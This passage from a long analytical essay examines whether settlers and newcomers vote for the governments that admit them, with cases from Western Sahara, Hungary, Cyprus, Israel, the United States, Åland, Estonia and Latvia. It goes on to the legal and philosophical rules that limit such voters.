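The approved total was not far above the number of Sahrawis in the 1974 census, although that census had included children. Morocco had failed to get most of its candidates from the disputed groups onto the roll. Rejected applicants could appeal, however, and the commission received about 131,000 appeals, three for every two approved voters. Morocco wanted full hearings, which could have meant repeating much of the identification process, while Polisario wanted narrow grounds for appeal. In February 2000 Secretary-General Kofi Annan warned that a referendum might be years away and that the plan had no way to enforce the result if the losing side rejected it.

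### Baker's wider electorate

Baker then looked for a compromise that did not depend on finishing the list. His first proposal, in 2001, offered the territory autonomy within Morocco, with a referendum on its final status within five years. Anyone who had lived there for the year before that referendum could have voted. Morocco accepted, but Polisario and Algeria refused because a roll based on one year's residence would have included most of the settlers.

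His second plan, in 2003, admitted three groups of adults: those on the UN's provisional list of December 1999, those on the refugee agency's list for repatriation from the camps, and those who had lived in Western Sahara continuously since 30 December 1999. The third group included settlers who had arrived by that date but not later ones. For the four or five years before the referendum, an elected local authority would run much of the territory's internal affairs. Only people in the first two groups could elect it, so the settlers could vote on the territory's final status but not on its interim government.

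Polisario unexpectedly accepted, even though the settlers might outnumber its own supporters. Morocco refused, and said it would not accept a vote with independence as an option. Its refusal may also mean that it could not count on the settlers' votes, but no ballot was ever held to test this. Baker resigned in 2004. Three years later Morocco offered its own autonomy plan, under which the population would vote on the negotiated autonomy statute, not on independence.

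The Security Council moved much closer to that position in October 2025. Resolution 2797 took Morocco's proposal as the basis for negotiations and said that genuine autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty could be a most feasible solution. Eleven members voted for it, Russia, China and Pakistan abstained, and Algeria did not take part. The resolution still calls for an agreed settlement that provides for the self-determination of the Sahrawi people. It does not recognize Moroccan sovereignty outright or specify who would vote on a settlement. If negotiators agree on autonomy and put it to a popular vote, they will again have to decide whether the settlers can take part.

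### Who gained from waiting

New Caledonia's parties agreed on the rules for the referendum roll in 1998, twenty years before the first vote. People who moved there in the meantime added to the population, but few of them could vote in the referendums. Over the same period, young Kanak came of age, independence parties gained seats in the Congress, and their leaders governed two of the three provinces. Loyalists got two decades of relative peace under French rule and still won the first two referendums, though by a smaller margin in the second. Since 2021, delay has kept New Caledonia French, as loyalists want, but has also kept most of the voting restrictions they oppose.

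While the argument over the voter roll in Western Sahara continued, Morocco held most of the land. It used the time to bring in settlers, build towns and ports, and win foreign support, including United States recognition of its sovereignty in 2020. About half a million people now live in the area it controls, many times the number of Sahrawis in the Spanish census. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 forbids an occupying power from moving its own civilians into occupied territory, but it did not prevent the settlement.

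Polisario also had reasons to hold out during the 1990s, when giving way on the disputed tribes might have lost it the referendum. Refusing a padded voter roll kept its claim alive, and the UN still lists Western Sahara among the territories awaiting decolonization. But its supporters in the camps have suffered greatly from the delay. The UN estimates that about 170,000 refugees live there, and even the youngest Sahrawis counted in Spain's 1974 census are now over fifty.

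## Do newcomers vote for the government that let them in?

Some groups do, but others vote against it. In three consecutive elections, ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries gave more than nine in ten of their postal votes to the party that had made them citizens. In Israel, most immigrants from the Soviet Union voted against the governing party in the first election after they arrived. Loyalty rates are usually hard to measure because newcomers' ballots are counted with everyone else's. Hungary has the best figures because it counts non-residents' votes separately.

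### Hungary's postal voters

The Treaty of Trianon of 1920 left about a third of ethnic Hungarians outside Hungary. A 2004 referendum on offering their descendants citizenship failed because too few people voted. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's right-wing party, Fidesz, came to power and passed a law that let these descendants become citizens without moving to Hungary. *Diasporas Intertwined*, from the European Center for Populism Studies, dates their voting rights to 2011. By February 2014 about 510,000 people had taken the citizenship oath.

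Scholars disagreed from the start about Hungary's motive for offering dual citizenship to ethnic Hungarians abroad. In a debate between Blatter, Kovács and colleagues (2010), Kovács saw it as a first step towards giving them the vote and so entrenching a nationalist majority. Erin Jenne and Stephen Deets called it mainly a "dog and pony show" for voters at home. All the major parties supported the citizenship law, even the Socialists, who had opposed the idea in 2004 (GLOBALCIT's *Hungary*), which suggests that it was popular at home. But a poll cited in Political Capital's *Dual citizenship poses risks only in Slovak and Hungarian relations* found that only 23 per cent of Hungarians wanted to give ethnic Hungarians abroad the vote, so a party that wanted only to please voters at home could have offered citizenship without it.

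Hungary elects 106 of its 199 members of parliament in constituencies and 93 from national party lists. Citizens with no registered address in Hungary can vote by post, but only for a list.

| Election | Valid postal votes | Fidesz's share | Fidesz's seats in parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | About 128,000 | 95.5 per cent | 133 |
| 2018 | About 225,000 | 96.2 per cent | 133 |
| 2022 | 264,031 | 93.9 per cent | 135 |
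| 2026 | About 336,000 | 84.2 per cent | 52 |

These votes changed very few seats. They were probably worth one seat in each of the 2014 and 2018 elections, or two at most. XpatLoop's *Hungarian Mail-In Votes Add One More Seat to Fidesz-KDNP's 135* (2022) reported that they had given Fidesz a 136th seat in an interim count, but the party's final total was 135. In 2026 they won Fidesz one extra seat, according to *Hungary's electoral system and the 2026 minority vote* by Kállai, Majtényi and Nagy.

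Hungarian Conservative's *Citizenship and Voting Rights in the Hungarian Diaspora* argues that votes from across the border never decided an election. They never changed who governed, but a single seat mattered a great deal in 2014 and 2018, because Fidesz won exactly the 133 seats needed for a two-thirds majority, which can amend the constitution. Changes to the electoral system mattered more. Tóka (2019) shows that Fidesz's share of the vote inside Hungary fell by 9.5 points between 2010 and 2014 while its share of seats hardly changed, because it had rewritten the electoral law.

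### What happened in 2026

In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 seats and ended Orbán's sixteen years in power. Fidesz's share of the postal vote fell by almost ten points, and Tisza took 13.8 per cent. But the number of postal votes for Fidesz rose from about 248,000 in 2022 to 283,000, while those for other parties rose from 16,000 to 53,000. The lower share could therefore come entirely from people who had not voted before, without any earlier Fidesz voters switching. Because more people voted, Fidesz's lead over its main rival among postal voters stayed at about 237,000 votes despite its lower share.

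Tisza won the national list by about 920,000 votes. To catch up, Fidesz would have needed another 1.3 million postal voters with the same preferences, about four times as many as took part.

Hungarians who had emigrated but kept an address at home had to vote in person at an embassy or consulate. Krastev (2020), in *The Fear of Shrinking Numbers*, argues that Orbán made voting easy for ethnic Hungarians across the border and harder for emigrants in the West because he knew which group supported him. The figures fit that explanation. In a 2026 exit poll of 3,905 people at foreign missions, reported by Daily News Hungary, 80 per cent had voted for Tisza's list and 7 per cent for Fidesz. A volunteer group ran the poll at selected polling stations, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap between the two groups is very large.

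The arrangement did not work entirely in Fidesz's favour. Emigrants with an address in Hungary can vote in a constituency as well as for a list, according to Hispán's report for the Council of Europe, *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (2026). Tisza gained three constituencies when officials added the late-counted votes, according to bne IntelliNews' *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza* (2026). Postal voters have no constituency vote, so these gains must have come from ballots cast at diplomatic missions and by people voting away from home within Hungary.

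### Can the postal count be trusted?

The count may overstate how many people chose Fidesz freely. Anyone may hand in another person's postal ballot without written authority. Political Capital (2026), in a report with five other Hungarian groups, describes organizations close to Fidesz collecting ballots door to door in Romania and Serbia while campaigning for the party. Entries on the postal register last ten years and officials do not remove the dead, so thousands of ballots go to people who have died.

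In November 2026 a leaked recording of a briefing raised the suspicion that activists of VMSZ, the main Hungarian party in Serbia's Vojvodina region, had helped cast ballots that other people had filled in. The Hungarian consul in Subotica had attended the briefing, and the foreign ministry opened an inquiry, according to Portfolio.hu's *Választási csalás gyanúja merült fel az állítólag a Fidesz érdekében szervezett vajdasági* (2026).

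Fraud would have inflated the number of votes much more than the loyalty rate. If half of Fidesz's 247,957 postal votes in 2022 had been fake, its share of the remaining postal votes would still have been 88.5 per cent, because so few people voted for anyone else. Pressure on real voters is harder to correct for. Someone who fills in a ballot in front of a party's collector does not have a secret ballot, and we cannot calculate how that person would have voted alone.

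### Settlers in Northern Cyprus

After Turkey invaded northern Cyprus in 1974, the Turkish Cypriot authorities brought in settlers from Turkey and gave them houses, land and citizenship. Greek Cypriots and many left-wing Turkish Cypriots assumed that the settlers voted as a bloc and kept the right-wing parties closest to Ankara in power.

Mete Hatay tested this in *Beyond Numbers* (2005), a report for the Peace Research Institute Oslo. He compared election results in villages where settlers lived with results elsewhere, and interviewed politicians of Turkish origin. He found that settlers divided their votes among several parties and that right-wing parties also relied on the votes of native Turkish Cypriots. Parties that claimed to speak for settlers remained small. Village results are weak evidence about the many immigrants who live in towns, but they are enough to rule out the idea that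 settlers vote as a disciplined bloc.

The referendum of April 2004 is often cited as a test. About 65 per cent of voters in the north backed a United Nations plan to reunite Cyprus, although it would have limited how many settlers could stay. Greek Cypriots rejected the plan, so it lapsed. If settlers cast a quarter of the votes in the north, which is only an assumption, and all of them voted no, then 87 per cent of native Turkish Cypriots must have voted yes. That seems high, given that parties for and against the plan had won 25 seats each in the north's parliament four months earlier.

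Even a reliable breakdown of the vote would be little evidence of the settlers' loyalty, because Turkey's government supported the plan while their other patron, the Turkish Cypriot leader Rauf Denktaş, campaigned against it. The presidential election of October 2025 was a clearer test of Ankara's influence. Tufan Erhürman, who favours a federation with the Greek Cypriots, beat the Turkish-backed incumbent by about 63 per cent to 36. That margin would have been very hard to reach if the settlers had voted as a bloc for the incumbent.

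### Israel's Soviet-born voters

Israel's Law of Return, passed in 1950, lets Jews and their close relatives become citizens on arrival. When the Soviet Union relaxed its exit rules in 1989, hundreds of thousands of people moved to Israel within three years and could vote almost at once. Krastev cites Israel as a country where a change in the population changed its politics.

The right-wing Likud party led the government during the largest wave, and its prime minister, Yitzhak Shamir, welcomed the immigrants as a reason to keep the occupied territories. Many of them could not find suitable work or housing. By most estimates, about half voted for the Labour party in the June 1992 election and fewer than a quarter for Likud. The parties that kept Likud out of office together had 61 of 120 seats, so the newcomers probably decided the result.

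In 1996, when Israelis first elected their prime minister directly, most Soviet-born voters switched from Labour to Likud's Benjamin Netanyahu, who beat Labour's Shimon Peres by fewer than 30,000 votes. A new party for immigrants won seven seats in parliament that year. In 1999 most Soviet-born voters backed Labour's Ehud Barak, helping him defeat Netanyahu. Estimates of how the immigrants voted come from surveys and from results in areas where many of them lived, so the exact shares are uncertain, but most of the group voted against the incumbent in all three elections from 1992 to 1999.

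The immigrants had little reason to thank any one party for their citizenship, since the law granting it was forty years old and nearly all Jewish parties supported it. They could also vote against a government over unemployment without risking their right to stay. Likud would have done better in the 1992 election if fewer immigrants had come.

### Naturalization and elections in the United States

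American politicians have tried both to block and to speed up naturalization. In 1798 the Federalists raised the residence requirement from five years to fourteen because Irish and French immigrants supported Thomas Jefferson's party. Jefferson won anyway, and Congress restored the five-year rule in 1802.

In *Electoral Cycles, Partisan Effects and U.S. Naturalization Policies*, Drometer and Méango (2017) compared the number of naturalizations over time in each of the 48 contiguous states from 1965 to 2012, adjusting for the state's population, income and number of eligible immigrants. Naturalizations were about 5 per cent higher in presidential election years, and 3 to 6 per cent higher under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones.

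More people may apply for citizenship when an election is near, so Drometer and Méango also studied the acceptance rate, the number of naturalizations divided by the number of applications. The election-year effect was smaller on this measure and mostly not statistically significant. The party effect remained, with the acceptance rate about ten percentage points higher under Democrats.

Two further results are what one would expect if governments were after votes:

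- In states with many electoral votes and a close result, naturalizations under Democratic presidents were 15 to 18 per cent higher than in a Republican president's first year. In safe states there was no such difference.
- Naturalizations of Latin Americans, who mostly vote Democratic, were up to 38 per cent higher under Democrats. Those of people from Vietnam and Laos, who have leaned Republican, were no higher and possibly lower.

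A general improvement in efficiency before elections would not produce that pattern. But the acceptance rate is a rough estimate, because state figures for applications did not exist for most of the period. Drometer and Méango instead divided the national total among the states in proportion to their eligible immigrants. The resulting rates run from 2.5 per cent to more than 1,800 per cent, and the highest of these cannot be real. The study also covers only nine presidents, and its 48 states are not separate tests of the effect of a president's party, because they all have the same president. The results do hold without Reagan, Clinton and Nixon's second term.

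The best-known accusation concerns Citizenship USA, a drive to clear the backlog of citizenship applications between August 1995 and September 1996. Critics said that Vice President Al Gore's office had pushed immigration officials to create voters in key states. Drometer and Méango report that a review found processing errors in about 91 per cent of cases, and that some 75,000 people with arrest records became citizens. This is good evidence of haste, but much of the evidence about motive comes from a book by David Schippers, who had been the House Republicans' chief counsel in Clinton's impeachment. The backlog was also real, partly because many people who had gained legal status in a 1986 amnesty had recently become eligible for citizenship.

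Even if every extra naturalization was political, the gain was small. An average state naturalized about 7,500 people a year in this period, so an 18 per cent increase would have added 1,350. If six in ten of them voted and 70 per cent of those chose the Democrat, each year's extra citizens would have improved his margin by 324 votes. These gains could decide a contest as close as Florida's in 2000, where the margin was 537 votes, but few others.

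The loyalty rate has also varied widely. Drometer and Méango cite Democratic leads of 18 to 51 points among voters of Latin American origin in presidential elections since 1980, which correspond to loyalty rates of roughly 0.59 to 0.76. Pew Research Center's surveys of confirmed voters show that the Democratic lead among naturalized citizens of all origins fell from 21 points in 2020 to four in 2024. These voters preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 59 per cent to 38, but Kamala Harris to Trump by only 51 to 47.

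### Do parties import voters?

Politicians on the right in the United States and Europe often claim that their opponents admit immigrants to gain voters. The most extreme version comes from the French writer Renaud Camus, whose 2011 book *The Great Replacement* imagines immigrants entirely displacing Europe's existing population. Krastev treats the book as an expression of fear, but he also makes a milder claim that deserves a proper test, which is that governments always consider how newcomers might vote when deciding whether to grant them political rights.

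Some evidence supports the claim that governments admit immigrants to win votes. Immigrants have often favoured the left, and the American figures suggest that presidents' parties affected who became a citizen and where. Schmutz and Verdugo found that left-wing mayors in France attracted more immigrants. However, a party can expect to benefit from a policy that it adopted for other reasons, such as filling jobs, reuniting families or meeting a duty to refugees. To show that votes were the reason, one would want evidence like that found at Westminster, such as internal papers that state the aim. A speech welcoming a more diverse electorate is much weaker evidence.

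Admitting immigrants is also a slow way to gain votes. In the United States a permanent resident normally waits five years before applying for citizenship and then several months for a decision. By then the other party may be in office. Many residents never apply, including about a third of eligible Mexican immigrants in the figures that Drometer and Méango cite.

Existing voters may also react against the party that admits newcomers. *Do Enfranchised Immigrants Affect Politicians' Behavior?* examines Britain, where Irish and Commonwealth citizens can vote in national elections as soon as they settle, while most other foreigners must first become British. This rule is a remnant of the Empire, and Parliament did not design it to capture immigrant votes. The study compares members of parliament by how many immigrants from each group their constituencies received between 1972 and 2011. To reduce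 bias from immigrants choosing places for political reasons, it predicts where they would settle based on where earlier arrivals from the same country lived.

When the share of immigrants with the vote rose by five percentage points, members mentioned immigrants on about two more days a year, and in warmer language. But members also became 12.3 percentage points more likely to vote for tighter immigration rules. Immigrants without the vote had the opposite effects. Members were probably courting the new voters with speeches while reassuring other constituents by voting to limit further arrivals. Labour still lost vote share over time in constituencies with more enfranchised immigrants, while the Greens and right-wing populists gained.

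American research also finds that existing citizens' reaction matters. Drometer and Méango cite a 2016 paper by Mayda, Peri and Steingress in which a larger share of naturalized migrants among voters reduced the Republican vote. In a later version, published in 2022, the three economists found that highly skilled immigration reduced the Republican vote but less skilled immigration increased it, mainly through its effect on how existing citizens voted. A party that admitted large numbers of less skilled workers could therefore lose more votes than it gained.

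The governments of Hungary and Bahrain chose new citizens by ancestry or background, and could grant citizenship without the usual years of residence. Hungary's new voters also lived abroad, so they did not compete with existing citizens for housing or jobs. Most immigration policies, by contrast, admit people with varied origins and opinions, and whichever party governs next can compete for their support. The evidence shows that electoral calculation sometimes influences how fast officials process citizenship applications, but not that governments in the United States or Western Europe set the overall level of immigration to win elections.

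### Why loyalty lasts or fades

A government gets the highest loyalty rates when it can choose its voters well. Hungary offered citizenship to people with Hungarian ancestry, who had to apply for it and register separately to vote. People who disliked Fidesz or had no interest in Hungarian politics could drop out at either stage. The 94 per cent figure therefore applies to a self-selected group rather than to all ethnic Hungarians in the region.

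Dependence can keep such voters loyal. Waterbury (2025) describes substantial Hungarian subsidies for minority schools, culture and media in neighbouring countries, and later for businesses. In Romania, according to Kállai and colleagues, the money and the collection of ballots came to depend on one organization, the Democratic Alliance of Hungarians (RMDSZ), and media sympathetic to Fidesz dominated. In 2022 the VMSZ leader in Vojvodina said he would be surprised if support there for Hungary's ruling parties was below 95 per cent (Daily News Hungary, *Hungary Election 2022*, 2022). Bahrain's recruits depend on the state even more, because it can take back their jobs, homes and passports.

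Fear of the alternative can win newcomers' votes without any payment. Many Vietnamese Americans had fled a communist government and favoured the Republicans for their anti-communism, although the party won only 51 per cent of the group's vote in 2008. Drometer and Méango note that the party's appeal was strongest among older people and the first generation. People who did not live through the original danger have less reason to base their vote on it.

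Loyalty also fades when newcomers can manage without their patron, or when the patron disappoints them. Soviet-born Israelis had secure citizenship, a choice of large parties and soon a party of their own. Citizenship itself may help people become independent. *Naturalization Fosters the Long-Term Political Integration of Immigrants* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Pietrantuono, 2015) compared otherwise similar immigrants who had narrowly won or narrowly lost secret ballots on their citizenship in Swiss towns. Years later, the new citizens were more likely to vote and knew considerably more about politics. Citizenship therefore makes newcomers more valuable to a party that keeps their support, but also better able to judge that party.

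Magyar's government has controlled the budget that funded the subsidies since May 2026, so Hungary's next election will show how much of its postal voters' loyalty came from dependence. Ethnic Hungarians at a festival in Transylvania in July were still cool towards him, and 24.hu's *Itt sosem fogják tárt karokkal várni Magyar Pétert* (2026) takes its title from a remark that people there would never welcome him with open arms. In the November election for the Hungarian minority's council in Vojvodina, VMSZ won about 70 per cent of the vote and a newly formed rival won nearly 30 per cent. If the postal vote moves towards Tisza at the next Hungarian election, money and organization probably mattered more than gratitude to Orbán.

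## Which rules stop new voters from taking control, and are they fair?

International law forbids an occupying state from settling its own civilians in territory it occupies, but the ban has often failed to stop determined governments. Rules on voting and citizenship have had more effect. Estonia's citizenship law cut the country's electorate by two-fifths between 1991 and 1992. Such rules can protect earlier inhabitants from the effects of a policy they never accepted, but they do so by excluding people who may have done nothing wrong.

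### The ban on settling occupied territory

Article 49(6) of the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids an occupying power to "deport or transfer parts of its own civilian population" into territory it occupies. The convention did not list this among the "grave breaches" that states must prosecute, but a later protocol did, as Dinstein (2011) explains in *Other major issues relating to belligerent occupation*. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, made such transfers a war crime, whether carried out "directly or indirectly" (Article 8(2)(b)(viii), reproduced in the University of Nottingham's *Transferring own civilians into occupied territory*). Individual officials can therefore stand trial, but usually only if their own state or the state where the crime took place has joined the court, and Morocco has not joined.

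Most settlers move by choice, so the ban on transfer would not cover them if "transfer" implied force. The International Court of Justice considered this question for the West Bank and East Jerusalem, which Israel has held since 1967. Its non-binding *Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* held that the ban covers any measure to organize or encourage settlement. The judges cited Israel's financial incentives for people and businesses, its spending on roads and water systems, and its practice of legalizing outposts that settlers had built in breach of Israeli law. They added that a transfer is unlawful even if it displaces none of the local population.

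The court found by 14 votes to 1 that Israel must stop new settlement and evacuate the existing settlers, according to Becker's *Introductory Note to Legal Consequences Arising from the Policies and Practices*. It also found, by 11 votes to 4, that Israel's whole presence in the territory was unlawful. Three judges who criticized other parts of the opinion still agreed, in the *Joint opinion of Judges Tomka, Abraham and Aurescu*, that the settlements breach Article 49. The legal adviser to Israel's foreign ministry had reached the same conclusion in September 1967.

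Julia Sebutinde, the only judge who voted against, thought the court should have declined to give an opinion. Her *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Sebutinde* (2024) calls the result a one-sided "forensic audit" that left out the history of the conflict. Law for Palestine's *Thematic organisation of the International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion* reproduces her objection that the court had no evidence that Israel had forced settlers to move. Israel National News reported that Israel's foreign ministry rejected the opinion as a mixture of politics and law.

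The majority's reading of "transfer" is more convincing. The first paragraph of Article 49 bans "forcible" transfers of the local population, but the sixth paragraph leaves that word out. A ban only on forcing a government's own citizens to settle would also do little to protect the people already living there, since the government can usually find volunteers.

Eugene Kontorovich, an American law professor, makes a different objection, based on how states have behaved. He examined eight occupations since 1949 in which civilians moved into the occupied territory, including those of East Timor, Western Sahara and northern Cyprus. He found no support in state practice for the idea that merely helping settlers breaks the rule, according to Daily Alert's *A Global Study of Settlements in Occupied Territories*. According to a summary on Israel Seen, no international body described the other cases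 as violations of Article 49(6) or endorsed removing settlers as a remedy.

Kontorovich's survey is good evidence that governments apply the rule selectively. It is weaker evidence of what the rule means, because a government may keep quiet about an ally's settlers for reasons unrelated to law. His claim about remedies also fits Cyprus poorly, since the 2004 UN plan would have limited how many Turkish settlers could stay.

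The wording also leaves gaps. *Settlers in Syria* describes how Turkey apparently steered Sunni Arabs from elsewhere into formerly Kurdish districts of northern Syria. If they were Syrians, they were hardly part of Turkey's "own civilian population", even though their arrival changed who lived there.

The largest gap in Article 49(6) is that it applies only to occupied territory. It does not restrict Han migration to Xinjiang, which other states recognize as part of China, or a council's sale of flats in Westminster. Nor did it forbid what Messmer proposed for New Caledonia, because France held the islands as its own territory, not as a wartime occupier. In 1980 the UN General Assembly called on states to prevent a systematic influx of settlers into colonial territories, but its resolution was not binding.

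### Making newcomers wait

A government can let people come and still delay their right to vote. A wait of a few weeks gives officials time to check that someone lives in the district, while a wait of several years is meant to protect the people already there from being outvoted.

American courts let states make new residents wait a short time before voting, but not a long time. In *Carrington v. Rash* (1965), Texas defended a rule that barred soldiers who had moved to the state from voting there, because it feared that soldiers from a large base could outvote the other residents of a small town. The US Supreme Court ruled that Texas could check whether a soldier was a genuine resident, but could not exclude residents because of how they might vote. In *Dunn v. Blumstein* (1972), the Court struck down Tennessee's requirement of a year's residence and thought 30 days was ample time to prevent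 fraud.

The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, recommends that a country impose a residence requirement on its own citizens only for local and regional elections, and that the requirement be no longer than six months. It allows a longer period to protect a national minority.

Åland is the best-known example. These Finnish islands in the Baltic have about 30,000 inhabitants, most of whom speak Swedish. The islanders wanted to join Sweden when Finland became independent, but in 1921 the League of Nations left the islands with Finland in return for guarantees, including a five-year wait before mainland Finns could vote in island elections. The guarantee survives as the "right of domicile", which a person needs to vote for Åland's parliament or stand for it, and to own land there without special permission. Finnish citizens who speak adequate Swedish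 can apply after five years' unbroken residence. A child who is a Finnish citizen and lives on the islands gets the right if either parent has it. Someone who moves away loses it after five years.

The islanders had reason to worry, because 25,000 adults moving there, fewer than one Finn in 200, could outvote everyone else. The five-year wait to vote is longer than a Finnish parliament's four-year term, so a government that sent its supporters to Åland would normally face the national electorate before they could vote there. This deters a politician who needs to win the next election, but a state that wanted to hold the islands permanently could wait five years. Finland's parliament cannot shorten the period alone, because changes to the autonomy law need Åland's consent.

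It is hard to tell how much the right of domicile has achieved. More than four in five islanders still speak Swedish as their first language, but Åland's Swedish-language schools and its limits on land ownership also help explain that, and no Finnish government is known to have tried to outnumber the islanders with settlers. The right is easier to defend than New Caledonia's frozen roll, because newcomers know how to qualify and can do so within a few years. Still, a Finnish speaker who never learns Swedish can live and pay taxes in Åland for decades without a vote for its parliament, though they can vote in Finland's national elections.

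### Who became a citizen of Estonia and Latvia?

Estonia and Latvia could not control migration under Soviet rule. After regaining independence in 1991, they restricted citizenship instead. Both regarded the Soviet takeover of 1940 as illegal and held that their pre-war republics had never ended. The citizens of 1940 and their descendants were therefore still citizens by law, but people who had arrived since were not.

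Between 1940 and 1989, the non-Estonian share of Estonia's population rose from around 10 per cent to 38.5 per cent, according to *Report on Citizenship Law: Estonia* (Järve and Poleshchuk, 2019). The citizenship law that Estonia restored in 1992 based citizenship on descent, not ethnicity. About 80,000 non-Estonians qualified at once through their families, while ethnic Estonians who had arrived after 1940 had to naturalize. But the law excused ethnic Estonians from the language test, and more than 25,000 people used this easier procedure.

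The dates mattered as much as the criteria. Applicants needed two years' residence, counted from 30 March 1990 at the earliest, and then had to wait another year. Nobody could therefore naturalize by the ordinary route until March 1993, after voters had approved a constitution and elected a parliament. The number of eligible voters fell from 1,144,309 in March 1991 to 689,319 in the summer of 1992. Every member of the parliament elected in September 1992 was an ethnic Estonian.

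Supporters of the law could argue that independence was still fragile. Soviet and then Russian troops stayed until 1994, and many settlers had come to serve or work for the Soviet state. But settlers could vote in the referendum of March 1991, which was open to nearly all permanent residents, and about 78 per cent of voters chose independence. Ethnic Estonians were only about three-fifths of the population, so many non-Estonians must have voted yes or not voted. Letting more residents vote would more likely have changed later decisions, such as those on language, schools and relations with Russia.

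Lithuania made the opposite choice and offered citizenship to nearly all permanent residents. Russian speakers made up a far smaller share of its population, so including them carried less risk. A 1993 survey cited by Järve and Poleshchuk fits that explanation. In it, 52 per cent of respondents in Latvia, 44 per cent in Estonia and 12 per cent in Lithuania supported limiting citizenship to descendants of pre-war citizens.

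Many of the people who lost the vote in Estonia and Latvia, or never received it, had no other citizenship after the Soviet Union dissolved. Estonia describes them as having "undetermined citizenship", and Latvia calls them "non-citizens". The table lists them separately from residents with foreign passports.

| Country | Residents without the country's citizenship in the 1990s | Undetermined citizenship or "non-citizens", early 2026 | Citizens of other countries, early 2026 |
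|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 32 per cent (1992) | 4.3 per cent | 13.5 per cent |
| Latvia | 29.4 per cent (1995) | 8.7 per cent | 3.4 per cent |

The recent figures come from Statistics Estonia's *1,360,745 people* and the Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia's *Latvia has a population of 1.845 million* (2026), and Latvia's earlier figure comes from the *Latvia Human Development Report*. Russian citizens make up 5.5 per cent of Estonia's population, and Ukrainian citizens make up 4.6 per cent.

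Naturalization explains only part of the fall. Estonia naturalized 162,824 people between 1992 and September 2019, little more than a third of the number of adults it had disenfranchised. Others became Russian citizens, left or died. A 1995 law made the tests harder, and the number of new citizens dropped from 22,773 in 1996 to 8,124 in 1997.

Latvia did not begin naturalization until 1995, and at first it admitted applicants group by group. Svetlana Djačkova of the Latvian Center for Human Rights told LSM, in *Latvia marks 25 years of non-citizens*, that the years of delay were the biggest mistake, because they left people unsure about their future. Latvia's Foreign Ministry points out that non-citizens have the right to live in the country permanently and their status does not depend on ethnicity. But they cannot vote, even in local elections.

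The exclusion also affected people who had never migrated. Children born in Latvia after independence to two non-citizens did not become citizens automatically until 2020. Estonia made a similar change in 2016. At Estonia's 2021 census, 57.7 per cent of the second generation of foreign origin had Estonian citizenship, as did 75 per cent of the third generation, whose grandparents had come from abroad, according to Statistics Estonia's *Population census*.

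Estonia and Latvia declined to extend citizenship to a whole class of residents, then offered most of them a way to obtain it. This approach is harder for a ruler to use against particular enemies than Bahrain's practice of stripping individual opponents of citizenship, but it affected far more people.

### Estonia narrows the local vote

Estonia had softened the exclusion by letting non-citizens vote in local elections. On 26 March 2025 its parliament voted 93 to 7 to end this. Citizens of countries outside the European Union lost the local vote in July. Stateless residents could still vote in the October election, but lost the right on 1 March 2026.

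The first stage took the vote from 71,827 people, or 6.7 per cent of the electorate, according to *Public Distrust in the National Government in Estonia's 2025 Local Elections* (Kilp, 2025). In the border city of Narva, where most people speak Russian, the number of eligible voters fell by 36 per cent. The council of Kohtla-Järve, another largely Russian-speaking city, calculated that 48 per cent of its permanent residents would have no vote after both stages.

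The government presented the change as a security measure after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Rait Maruste, a former president of Estonia's Supreme Court, defended it in Verfassungsblog's *Narrowing the Estonian Electorate* (2025). He argued that citizenship is a bond of allegiance, that Russian law requires loyalty and military service from Russian citizens, and that local councils help choose Estonia's president. A reader, Bernhard Homa, called this ethnic discrimination and asked how Russia's actions could justify taking rights from people living in Estonia.

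Maruste's argument from allegiance is strongest for Russian and Belarusian citizens, though he assumes that people are loyal to the country whose passport they hold. The argument does not apply to stateless people, who owe allegiance to no foreign state. For them, he argues instead that they could have applied for Estonian citizenship and chose not to, often to keep easy travel to both Russia and the EU. But Estonia had known this for thirty years and had let them vote.

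Kohtla-Järve's council challenged the amendment and lost in October 2025. The Supreme Court of Estonia's *Judgment* (2025) was based mainly on procedure. A council can defend the powers of local government in such a case, but not the rights of individual residents, and parliament had followed the rules for amending the constitution. The judges also said that Estonia has no duty under international law to let non-citizens vote. They accepted that international guidelines discourage major changes to voting rules within a year of an election, but thought the required supermajority helped to ensure that the change did not serve only a few parties.

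The supermajority rule is a weak safeguard for the people who lost the vote, because none of them could vote for the parliament that took it away. Such a rule protects a minority of voters from the majority, but does little for residents who cannot vote. In April 2026 the Council of Europe's *Congress debates local elections in Estonia, North Macedonia, San Marino and Kosovo* recorded a recommendation that Estonia avoid changing local election rules so late.

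At first sight, the amendment barely affected the results. The Centre Party, which most Russian speakers had long supported, won 37 of the 79 seats on Tallinn's council, one fewer than in 2021. In Narva, the largest group was the list of Mihhail Stalnuhhin, whom the Centre Party had expelled for calling members of the government "fascists".

But the Centre Party was only three seats short of a majority in Tallinn, where, by Kilp's figures, 29,443 people had lost the right to vote. If they had turned out at the same rate as everyone else, about 61 per cent, and seats had followed votes exactly, winning nine in ten of their votes would have given the party 40 seats, a bare majority. Winning eight in ten would have given it about 39. These shares are guesses, and anger over the amendment may have brought out other Centre voters, but the change could still have decided who ran the capital.

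### Who belongs in the electorate?

Philosophers disagree about who should have a vote. The all-affected principle is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone who must obey the laws should have a vote.

The all-affected principle, which gives a vote to everyone a decision affects, gives settlers a clear claim, but also refugees whom the settlers replaced and many people who have never lived in the territory. A vote on Western Sahara's independence, for example, would affect taxpayers in Casablanca. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin argues that we cannot know whom a decision will affect until someone has decided what the options are, so the only safe electorate includes virtually everyone in the world. That rule would make it much easier for a state to outvote a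 small territory.

The all-subjected principle is more workable. Robert Dahl argued in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) that a democracy must include all adults subject to its laws, except people passing through and those found incapable. A Russian citizen who has lived in Narva for forty years must obey Estonian law, pay Estonian taxes and live with the city council's decisions. On this principle she should have a vote, regardless of her citizenship or her reason for coming.

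However, the all-subjected principle takes the present population as given. If a government drives out its opponents and settles its supporters, the supporters are subject to its laws and the exiles no longer are. The resulting electorate would satisfy the principle on the day of the vote. Judging whether the population changed fairly requires a second principle about how people came to be there.

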